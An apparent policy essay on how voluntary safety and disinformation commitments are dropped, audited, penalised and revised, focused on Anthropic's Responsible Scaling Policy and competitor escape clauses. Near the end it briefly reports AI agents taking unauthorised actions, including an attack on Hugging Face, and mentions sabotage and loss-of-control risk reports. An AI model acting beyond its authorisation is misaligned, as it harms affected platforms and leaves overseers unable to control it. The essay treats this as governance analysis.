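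WhatsApp and Messenger, which are in principle outside the DSA, dropped about 9% of their measures, while Facebook and Instagram dropped 14–15%. Meta owns all four, so politics cannot easily explain the gap. But the messaging apps had accepted so few measures in 2022 that they had little to drop.

Political advertising accounts for about 22% of the dropped subscriptions and fact-checking for about 18%. Most of the cuts were therefore in areas that neither the advertising bans nor the quarrel over fact-checking obviously explains. The prospect of audits and of the commitments gaining legal weight fits this wider pattern best. Politics probably made it easier to refuse fact-checking openly, but how much it added can't be measured from these figures.

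### What has happened under the code since

Google did not resubscribe to the measures it had dropped, despite the code's legal status. Its report for the second half of 2025, *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, marks all 28 political advertising and all 12 fact-checking measures as "not subscribed". Google also copied several answers from its previous report because it had nothing new to add. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) still relies on the subscription form from January 2025.

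A test during Ireland's 2025 presidential election shows how a platform can keep a commitment that achieves little. The platforms had agreed to run a rapid response system, through which approved organisations flag election content for priority review. EDMO Ireland's *New report examines if tech companies acted to protect Ireland's 2025 presidential* (2026) describes how researchers flagged posts that seemed to break the platforms' own rules. The platforms acted on half of all the flagged posts, but on only 13 of the 85 flagged as electoral disinformation. LinkedIn acted on none of the posts flagged to it. This did not necessarily break the code, because the platforms had promised to take part in the system, not to act on any particular flag.

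Other research is similarly discouraging. Science Feedback (2026) measured misleading content on major platforms twice and concluded that the platforms were persistently permissive. *Accountability in name only* (2026), a study based on transparency reports and a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, found that fact-checkers knew little about how their work affected platforms' decisions. Neither study shows what would have happened without the code. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research organisation, objects that the code never defined success, so platforms can report how many posts they labelled without showing that disinformation reached fewer people.

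Direct pressure has sometimes worked faster than the reporting cycle. In August 2026 Meta and TikTok agreed to fact-check claims about Spain's border at Ceuta, where nearly 100 people had died in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*, attributes the agreement to EU pressure. Both companies had kept some fact-checking commitments in 2025, so they still had a programme that officials could ask them to use.

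### Taking benefits away

An organiser can attach a benefit to each module and withdraw it from companies that refuse or neglect that module. The EU's code for general-purpose AI ties its legal benefit to individual chapters in this way.

Companies that drop part of a framework can often keep the general benefit of membership, even after losing the benefit tied to that part. EFCSN complains that platforms which dropped the fact-checking chapter still present themselves as signatories of the disinformation code. Some companies keep claiming a benefit they have lost completely. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with 12 companies that claimed to hold current certification under a transatlantic privacy scheme when it had lapsed. An organiser can make such claims harder by controlling how companies describe themselves, for instance by requiring "signatory of modules 1 and 3"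 wherever a company mentions the framework.

The benefit also has to outweigh the burden of complying with the module. When X left the disinformation code, it gave up whatever credit the code provided but kept its European users.

### Independent audits

Auditors can catch a company that signs a commitment and does not carry it out. The DSA requires each very large platform to hire an outside auditor every year to give an opinion on whether the platform has met each of its obligations. A platform that receives a negative opinion has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations.

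Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 of the 21 platforms with available reports received a negative overall opinion in the second year of audits. These overall opinions make compliance look worse than it was, because auditors gave negative opinions on only 6% of individual obligations, down from 11% a year earlier. Readers cannot tell from the overall opinion alone whether a platform had one serious failure or many.

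These audits first covered the disinformation code in the 2025–2026 cycle, and companies were still publishing the reports in December 2026. Audits of the hate speech code began earlier, and five of the seven platforms that had signed it included the results in their 2025 audit reports. TikTok had not yet included them, and X did not report on individual commitments.

An auditor can find that a company isn't complying without being able to make it comply. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that doing so would push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

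Audits can also encourage companies to sign only part of a code. An auditor examines only the commitments a company has accepted, so audits no longer cover Google's fact-checking. Audits discourage companies from breaking commitments but not from refusing them, which is a good reason to apply audits to core requirements that a company cannot decline.

Auditors whom companies choose and pay have a reason to please them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant,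 and the plants then polluted less. An AI framework could copy all three changes, but few people yet have the skills to audit an advanced model.

In the 2000s, after years of criticism, the US chemical industry's trade association began to require members of Responsible Care to have independent auditors certify their management systems. The studies that found no reduction in pollution from the programme used data from 2001 or earlier, so they do not show whether certification helped. This kind of certification also confirms that a company has procedures, not that its emissions have fallen.

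Pressure from a regulator seems to help companies keep voluntary promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied US industrial facilities between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to look for their own environmental violations and report them to the government. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor record.

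The two findings on pressure are compatible because inspections and threats work differently. A company that signs to escape a particular punishment has what it wanted once it signs, whereas regular inspections give it a reason to keep working to meet its commitments. The finding about poor records suggests that the AI companies whose promises would be most useful may be the least likely to keep them. Short and Toffel did not assign inspections at random, so other differences between the facilities could explain part of the pattern.

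### Expulsion

Expulsion takes away all the benefits of membership at once and shows the public that the organiser has lost confidence in a company. Organisers seldom use it against important members. An industry association depends on its members for money, and organisers who expel a leading AI developer from a framework lose influence over one of the companies they most need.

The UN Global Compact has removed thousands of companies, mainly for failing to file progress reports. A missing report is easier to prove than poor conduct, which leads to arguments about evidence. A company with a bad record can therefore stay in by filing on time.

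Companies can also resign first, as X did with the disinformation code. An organiser can reduce the advantage of resigning by publishing any unfinished investigation when a company leaves. A threat to suspend a company from a single module may be more believable than a threat to expel it, because the organiser can accept the consequences of a suspension.

### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

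One way a law can back up a voluntary framework is to impose the underlying duty on every company, so that a company can't avoid the duty by leaving the framework. X left the disinformation code in 2023 and was still fined €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2025, though for misleading verification badges and poor advertising transparency. DSA fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements, which exposes Meta to such a fine (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

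The other way is to require a company to publish its own framework and penalise it for breaking what it wrote. Three US states have adopted laws that rely on companies' own frameworks:

- **California's SB 53** has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers of the most capable models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the framework.
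- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It also requires published frameworks, but developers have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- **Illinois's SB 315** takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028.

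Illinois requires companies to hire an auditor. California's SB 53 does not, though it requires them to describe how they use outside assessors. Without an auditor, California's attorney general may depend on whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects, or on incidents that become public to learn of violations.

The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, while a 6% fine, which the DSA allows, would be $30 million. Fines for several violations could add up, and an official finding would also damage the company's reputation and help anyone suing it. But a company that stood to earn much more than $1 million from an early release might treat the fine as a business expense.

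Stelling and colleagues point out that it is also legally unclear what a court would accept as a violation under SB 53. A prosecutor would have difficulty proving that a company violated a framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards.

### Whether penalties make promises vaguer

A penalty for breaking a promise gives a company a reason to promise less. Suppose a precise commitment earns a company 5 credits and a vague one earns 3. Without penalties, the company prefers the precise commitment. If it has a 25% chance of missing the precise target and the fine for missing it is 12 credits, the expected fine is 3 credits. That reduces the value of the precise commitment to 2 credits, so the company chooses the vague one, which it can hardly break. A larger fine would make the vague commitment even more attractive.

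Penalties cannot fully explain the vague wording in AI frameworks. Most of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined used discretionary phrases for important actions such as pausing development, even though companies had published those frameworks before SB 53 took effect. Technical uncertainty and caution about competitors were probably enough to make companies write vaguely. LinkedIn's remark about auditing is better evidence that enforcement can discourage promises, although LinkedIn openly dropped the measures instead of rewriting them.

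Anthropic responded to SB 53 by separating its legal promises from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risk of losing control of a model. Anthropic said it would use this framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law.

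A separate voluntary policy gives Anthropic room to try safeguards that it is not sure it can deliver. If the company could be fined for missing any ambitious goal, its lawyers would have good reason to remove such goals.

Anthropic could break its voluntary policy without breaking the framework that California enforces. Readers may not notice which document contains a particular promise, and the company may get public credit for the stronger document while being legally answerable only for the other. SB 53 partly limits this problem by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. General consumer protection law may also apply if a company misdescribes its practices.

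The existence of two documents does not show that penalties made Anthropic's promises vaguer. To find out, an assessor would have to compare each commitment in the voluntary policy with its counterpart in the compliance framework and check whether the legal version has weaker verbs, fewer numbers or more exceptions. Comparing the versions from before and after SB 53 would also help, since both documents might have become vaguer together.

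Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to cherry-pick by specifying what a framework must contain. SB 53 lists topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but lets the company decide how strict to be on each. A stronger law could require a measurable threshold and a named person who can stop a release. It could also punish hiding a failure more severely than missing a target, so that companies lose less if they set an ambitious goal and admit they fell short.

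### Audits with no penalty in the White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 agreed to outside audits, but the government named no penalty for failing one. Duball reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". When asked about bad actors, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with them. He did not mention the FTC, which polices deceptive business claims and is the federal agency best placed to act if a company misrepresents its compliance.

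Like the auditors in Gujarat before the experiment, the Accord's auditors will work for the companies they assess. If an auditor finds that a company's controls do not work, the company faces embarrassment only if the finding becomes public. The audits could still be useful, since directors who receive a bad report may worry about investors or lawsuits. OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Duball's account of that case refers to a state computer-access law, so companies have legal reasons to fix their controls independent of the Accord.

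State law could supply the missing penalty. A signatory covered by California's SB 53 could write its Accord promises, such as keeping an external auditor, into the framework the law requires it to publish. The state attorney general could then seek a fine if the company broke them. The White House could ask signatories to do this without waiting for Congress, but a company could avoid the risk of a fine by keeping its Accord promises in a separate voluntary document.

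## Judging withdrawals, revisions and escape clauses

A company can keep every promise in its safety policy by rewriting the policy first. Most frontier safety frameworks allow this because the company that wrote the document can replace it, and a signatory of the EU's AI code can simply leave. But some revisions correct real mistakes. An assessor can separate the two in four steps:

1. Compare the old and new versions line by line, including footnotes, definitions and appendices.
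2. Sort each difference into stronger, weaker or clearer.
3. Check whether the change came just before the old wording would have forced the company to do something costly.
4. Weigh the reasons the company gives.

A revision strengthens a commitment if it requires the company to do more or act sooner, or if it leaves less to the company's judgement. Companies often describe a weaker commitment as a clarification. An assessor can test this description by looking for a case in which the old and new wording would require different conduct. If there is one, the change is more than a clarification. If the old wording could mean two things, the assessor should record which meaning the company chose.

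A suspiciously timed revision does not prove bad faith, since people often discover that a rule is badly worded only when they have to apply it. It helps to check whether the company then did something the old text would have prevented.

A reason is most persuasive when it rests on something nobody knew when the company made the promise. It also has to cover the whole change, because a company can justify one part of a revision and say nothing about the rest.

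Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test case because the company has published nine versions since September 2023 and given reasons for most of the changes.

### How Anthropic's escape clause widened

In the first version, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to apply the safeguards they required. A footnote contained an escape clause, and Anthropic later widened it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, trace the change:

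| Version | When Anthropic could proceed with weaker safeguards | What it had to do in return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
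| 3.0 (February 2026) | In general, because the promise to pause was gone | Explain its reasoning in a public report, and get approval from its board and an oversight trust if comparisons with rivals played a major part |

The change from version 1.0 to 2.0 weakened the commitment. The version 2.0 clause let Anthropic lower its own standards in response to a careless competitor, which is a much more common problem than an imminent catastrophe. The clause applied only if the competitor's conduct posed a serious risk to the world, and Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to that risk would then be small.

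A reader who knew only the main text of the policy would have missed all of this.

### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic lists what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several safeguards it had previously presented as its own commitments are now on the second list.

The most important change concerned security against theft by governments. RAND, a research organisation, grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5. SL4 is meant to stop most state-backed thieves. Williams and Freund note that SL4, which corresponded to a higher tier of safeguards in the old policy, now appears only as an industry-wide recommendation.

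The revision weakened Anthropic's promises about future models but left its protections for existing models in place. Anthropic still commits to its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including their security measures.

Anthropic's promises about future models are hard to value because it had deliberately left the later tiers largely undefined, hoping to define them as it learned more. Dropping them removed a demanding but vague obligation.

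Version 3.0 also added two kinds of document:

- **Risk Reports**, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, assess the overall risk from its models and explain why it decided to go ahead. They cover some models that only its own staff use.
- **The Frontier Safety Roadmap** sets public goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

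These additions strengthen the policy on disclosure, but they do not replace the pause, because a company can publish an accurate report on a dangerous model and release the model anyway. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy's categories, along with references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund point out that the new policy does not explain these removals. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to cause a catastrophe, but an assessor should record the removals as unexplained.

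### Checking the other versions

Some of the smaller revisions are more revealing about timing than Version 3.0, which got most of the attention. The table sorts ten changes, based mainly on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Change | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Maximum time between full evaluations goes from three months to six | Weaker | After Anthropic had missed the old deadline by three days |
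| 2.1 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Weaker | Less than two months before ASL-3 took effect |
| 2.2 | Excludes all sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Weaker | Eight days before ASL-3 took effect |
| 3.0 | Drops the pause commitment | Weaker | Before Anthropic had reached the higher levels |
| 3.0 | Removes the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research | Weaker | Two weeks after Anthropic reported difficulty ruling it out |
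| 3.0 | Adds Risk Reports and the Roadmap | Stronger | No sign of pressure from a deadline |
| 3.1 | States that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Clearer | No sign of pressure from a deadline |
| 3.2 | Lets the oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger | No sign of pressure from a deadline |
| 3.4 | Narrows the remaining threshold for automated AI research | Clearer or weaker | One week before models may have crossed it |
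| 3.4 | Guarantees unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, not to all regular-clearance staff | Weaker | As the company was growing |

The change in version 2.1 is easy to overlook. On its policy page, Anthropic describes that version as "minor updates" and mentions a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. The dropped promise appears only in the change log at the back of the policy. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and the same version did add a threshold beyond the ones that triggered ASL-3. Still, an Anthropic researcher had publicly cited the old promise as evidence that the policy would halt development if safeguards fell behind.

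Anthropic released version 2.2 shortly before it had to meet the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, more likely through clever prompts than through a stolen model. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but it would have been more convincing six months earlier, when the timing would not have raised the suspicion that Anthropic was weakening the standard in order to meet it.

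The timing of one change in version 3.0 looks worse. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned behaviour to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model had not reached that point, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February without that threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, so it had already done much of the work, but the new policy made such a case a recommendation rather than a requirement.

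### The threshold that Anthropic rewrote in July

The remaining threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if AI progress becomes twice as fast, or seems set to, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic changed the wording in July 2026. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

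Anthropic has therefore identified a case that the new wording excludes. The change weakened the policy if the old wording covered that case. If the old wording was ambiguous, Anthropic chose the less demanding reading. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has been hard to put into practice.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees that their catastrophic risk was low. METR had access to Anthropic's private data. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports METR's calculation that the private figures implied progress 1.97 times as fast, against a threshold of two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic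 leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

When a result is that close, a small change in a definition can decide it. But later events count against the idea that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to avoid ever meeting it. On 10 November, the company stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It could have waited, because it did not believe its latest released model had reached that level.

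The consequences are less clear. Several of Anthropic's commitments apply to a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. But the November decision was about the company's overall rate of progress, and the filing did not identify a model. An assessor should ask Anthropic which of those commitments now apply.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause is that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

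The argument is plausible but not new. Anthropic was already competing with other developers in 2023, and it put an escape clause in the first version in case one of them was reckless. The change was in how it expected governments to respond. It had hoped they would be helping to coordinate safeguards by the time models became very dangerous, but it found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

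Its second argument is that Anthropic had expected clear signs when a model crossed a danger threshold but found a "zone of ambiguity" instead. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. This is a good argument for separating the measurement of risk from what the measurement triggers. An independent assessor could also have removed much of the temptation not to admit a crossing, without Anthropic giving up its commitment to pause.

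Third, Anthropic argued that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company. Its example was RAND's finding that SL5 security is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. But the standard Anthropic moved to its industry-wide recommendations was SL4, which is less demanding. A company that wants to keep developing models quickly may be unable to meet SL4 either, but the finding about SL5 does not show that.

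### People who had understood the policy as binding

Many people had believed that the policy would force Anthropic to stop if its safeguards fell behind, and Zvi Mowshowitz collects their reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had publicly rebuked a critic who doubted that the policy made clear when the company would pause. After version 3.0, he maintained that he had meant only that the lines were clear at the time, not that Anthropic would never move them.

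Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He also accepts that it was easy to think the policy was a binding promise.

Karnofsky is right about the text, but a company is partly responsible for what its senior staff tell people, particularly when it benefits. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the policy's promises and that Anthropic gained from the impression its employees gave. He also sees a pattern, because many people had earlier understood Anthropic to have promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Some decided how much to support the company on that basis, and it later pushed the frontier anyway.

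Williams and Freund were negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worried less than other critics about the loss of the pause, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, but Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and, in most cases, decides what to redact. They also fear that other companies will cite the revision as an excuse to weaken their frameworks without adding anything in return. They conclude that whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

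### Is an honest revision better than a promise nobody will keep?

Williams and Freund defend the revision by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which in its view would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. The third option, which Williams and Freund prefer, was to drop the promise and explain why.

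Mowshowitz largely agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later or altering the policy just before a release. Outsiders can plan around a policy that describes what a company will actually do. Governments, for instance, have more reason to legislate if they know that no developer intends to stop unilaterally.

This is a good argument against secrecy, but it does not justify every honest revision. It assumes that the company would have broken its promise, which is the company's own decision. If predicting that it would break a promise were enough to excuse a company, no promise would bind it. The argument also leaves out intermediate options. Anthropic could have kept a duty to pause for a limited period, or kept the escape clause and let outsiders judge whether its conditions applied. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have required board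 approval before deploying models above a certain level, or committed to minimum spending on its safety goals.

A company that revises a commitment honestly must still face consequences. Anthropic benefited from its pause commitment for nearly two and a half years. If a company could get credit for a demanding promise and then withdraw it without consequences just by being candid, every company would have a reason to promise too much. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a correct decision to break a promise does not excuse a company from the consequences.

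Anthropic's actions later in 2026 complicate the argument further. The company disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which a model took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

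Anthropic paused twice in the nine months or so after it dropped its commitment to pause. Short delays were evidently more practical than its critics expected, and perhaps more than its own arguments had implied. They are still very different from stopping for as long as it takes to build safeguards against foreign governments. Anthropic also chose when to start each pause and set the conditions for resuming, so nobody outside the company could have insisted on either one.

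Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that significantly hurt the company. A six-week pause may not be long enough to meet that condition.

Anthropic still separates what it will do alone from what it wants everyone to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that would limit how fast AI can be used to build its successors, but says that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Nolan reports that Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

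### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

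OpenAI's clause is narrower than the one in Anthropic's version 2.0, which could apply when a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI's requires a release, and it sets a floor. But OpenAI decides whether each condition holds, and a phrase such as "meaningfully increase" gives it a lot of discretion.

The February 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's framework describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic's version 3.0 takes a similar position, but Google DeepMind took it a year earlier and drew much less criticism, probably because few people saw its framework as a promise to stop.

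Meta's framework of the same month included the comparison in its definition of danger rather than in a separate clause. The test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, so Meta's model might not meet it if a rival's model already made the attack possible. An assessor who searched the document for the word "competitor" would miss this.

SaferAI, the nonprofit whose researchers scored 12 frameworks in 2025, also tracks changes to them. It lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework replaced some precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with more general descriptions. In its July 2026 update, SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. Weakening a framework without explanation is worse evidence about a company than Anthropic's version 3.0,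 because Anthropic gave reasons that outsiders can test.

### How these clauses can lower everyone's standards

When several companies have competitor clauses, their safeguards can all fall to the level of the weakest, even though each clause looks reasonable by itself. Suppose three developers have safeguards rated 9, 7 and 4 out of 10, and each may lower its own to match the weakest rival. All three can end up at 4. If a fourth developer enters with safeguards rated 1, all four can end up at 1.

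A floor like OpenAI's helps a little, but the weakest company still determines everyone else's standard. If each company must stay at least one point above the weakest, the first two can fall only to 5. When the new developer arrives, all three can fall to 2.

Clauses based on added risk have a similar weakness. Suppose four companies each promise to release a model only if it adds no more than 10% to the risk that already exists. If that risk starts at 100, the first release can raise it to 110, the second to 121, the third to about 133 and the fourth to about 146. Every company has kept its promise, but the risk has risen by about 46%. Measuring the combined risk from all the releases against the original 100 would prevent this, though somebody would have to estimate the risk and divide the allowance among the companies.

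Companies do not have to use these clauses, and one that cares about its reputation may choose not to. The danger is greatest when each company believes the others are about to use them.

Clauses can also add obligations. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make a strong case for the safety of its work, it commits to match their overall safety. If it has clear evidence that it is alone in the lead, it will delay its own work until it can make a strong safety case. It also promises a significant effort to match any single safeguard that a competitor has shown to be better and that would cost Anthropic no more, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

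All three promises depend on evidence about rivals, much of which companies keep secret. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep the higher standard if it knew nothing about its competitors, while under the new one it can keep the lower standard in that case. This shift in the burden of proof may matter more in practice than the wording of any one clause.

### What happened to climate pledges

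Companies have been leaving and revising climate pledges for longer than AI commitments, and the results suggest that quitting is often cheap.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations convened in 2021, asked banks to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. The six largest US banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office. Republican politicians had been accusing such alliances of breaking competition law. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the requirement that they aim to limit warming to 1.5°C. HSBC still left in July and Barclays in August, and in October the members voted to end the alliance as a membership body.

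Several banks said they would keep their own climate targets after leaving the alliance, while Wells Fargo abandoned its net-zero goal for the emissions it finances about two months after it left. An assessor should therefore follow what a company does after leaving, since the departure alone does not show what it stopped doing. For organisers, the alliance's experience shows that weaker terms may not save a framework when members are leaving for political reasons.

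The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' emissions targets, handled unmet promises more openly. Companies that joined its 1.5°C campaign had two years to submit targets for approval. In March 2024 it publicly marked the commitments of 239 companies as removed because they had missed this deadline. They included Microsoft and Unilever, which lost their long-term net-zero commitments but kept shorter-term targets that the initiative had already approved. Such a label is useful because it applies to the specific promise that lapsed. The initiative could also apply it without judging companies' motives, since it only had to check whether they had submitted their targets on time.

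Without such a register, promises can disappear. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. They found that 88 companies (8%) missed their targets, 320 (31%) stopped reporting on theirs, and the remaining 61% met theirs.

The media reported on only three of the 88 companies that failed to meet their targets. Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in these companies' share prices, the tone of their press coverage or their environmental ratings, although press coverage and ratings had improved when companies first announced targets.

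With only 88 failures, the study could have missed a modest penalty, and investors may have expected some of the failures. Some companies whose targets disappeared may also have met those targets without saying so. AI developers face more scrutiny than most companies with emissions targets. Mowshowitz notes that nearly all mainstream coverage of version 3.0 described it as a retreat. The smaller changes in versions 2.1 and 2.2 are closer to the climate cases, since a reader had to open a change log to find them.

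### Rules for changing or leaving a framework

An organiser can make changes that weaken a commitment slower and more visible without forbidding them. Each of the following rules has a drawback, and most work better if they apply only to these changes. The Paris Agreement on climate change draws a similar distinction by letting a country make its national target more ambitious at any time.

A notice period gives others time to object or prepare. A country cannot give notice that it is leaving the Paris Agreement until three years after it joined, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. The United States gave notice in January 2025 and left in January 2026, so the rule delayed its exit but did not prevent it. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. A year would be too long for AI, where a threshold can become obsolete within months,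 but 60 or 90 days would have put time between the change to the ASL-3 security standard and the moment when it mattered. A company may be stuck with a bad rule during the notice period, though. An exception for emergencies would help, provided that someone other than the company has to agree that there is one.

Change logs take little work to keep, and Anthropic's is better than most. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of each completed or significantly changed goal, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. But the policy page has marked-up comparisons only for smaller revisions, not for versions 2.0 and 3.0. The log's entry for version 3.0 describes it only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation. An organiser should require a marked-up copy most of all when a company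 has rewritten the whole document, with a note showing where each old commitment went.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can therefore publish the justification after making the change, and the law sets no standard for its quality. The rule covers only the framework that the law requires. Anthropic's voluntary policy is a separate document from that framework, so the company could weaken the policy without having to justify the change under this rule.

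Outside approval is a stronger check. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. The trust must approve the outside reviewers for Risk Reports, but the policy gives it no veto over policy changes. An organiser could require an independent body to approve any change that weakens a commitment. That body would need technical expertise and access to confidential information, and it would sometimes block a sensible correction. Companies might also promise less initially if they expected their commitments to be hard to change.

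An expiry date suits a company that cannot predict far ahead. Promising to keep a safeguard until the end of 2027, for example, is more honest than making an open-ended promise that the company expects to revise. But the promise may lapse just when it is needed. To reduce that risk, the commitment could stay in force past its expiry date until the company publishes a replacement.

A duty to match a competitor's stronger safeguards is the most direct answer to clauses that let all companies lower their safeguards together. In the example with ratings of 9, 7 and 4, it would raise the two weaker companies towards 9. Anthropic's version applies only when the cost is comparable, which protects a small developer from having to copy a rich one but also gives a reluctant company an excuse not to match. A company could also avoid the duty by deliberately not finding out what its rivals were doing.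 An independent assessor with access to several developers could compare their safeguards in confidence and tell each company which ones it has to match.
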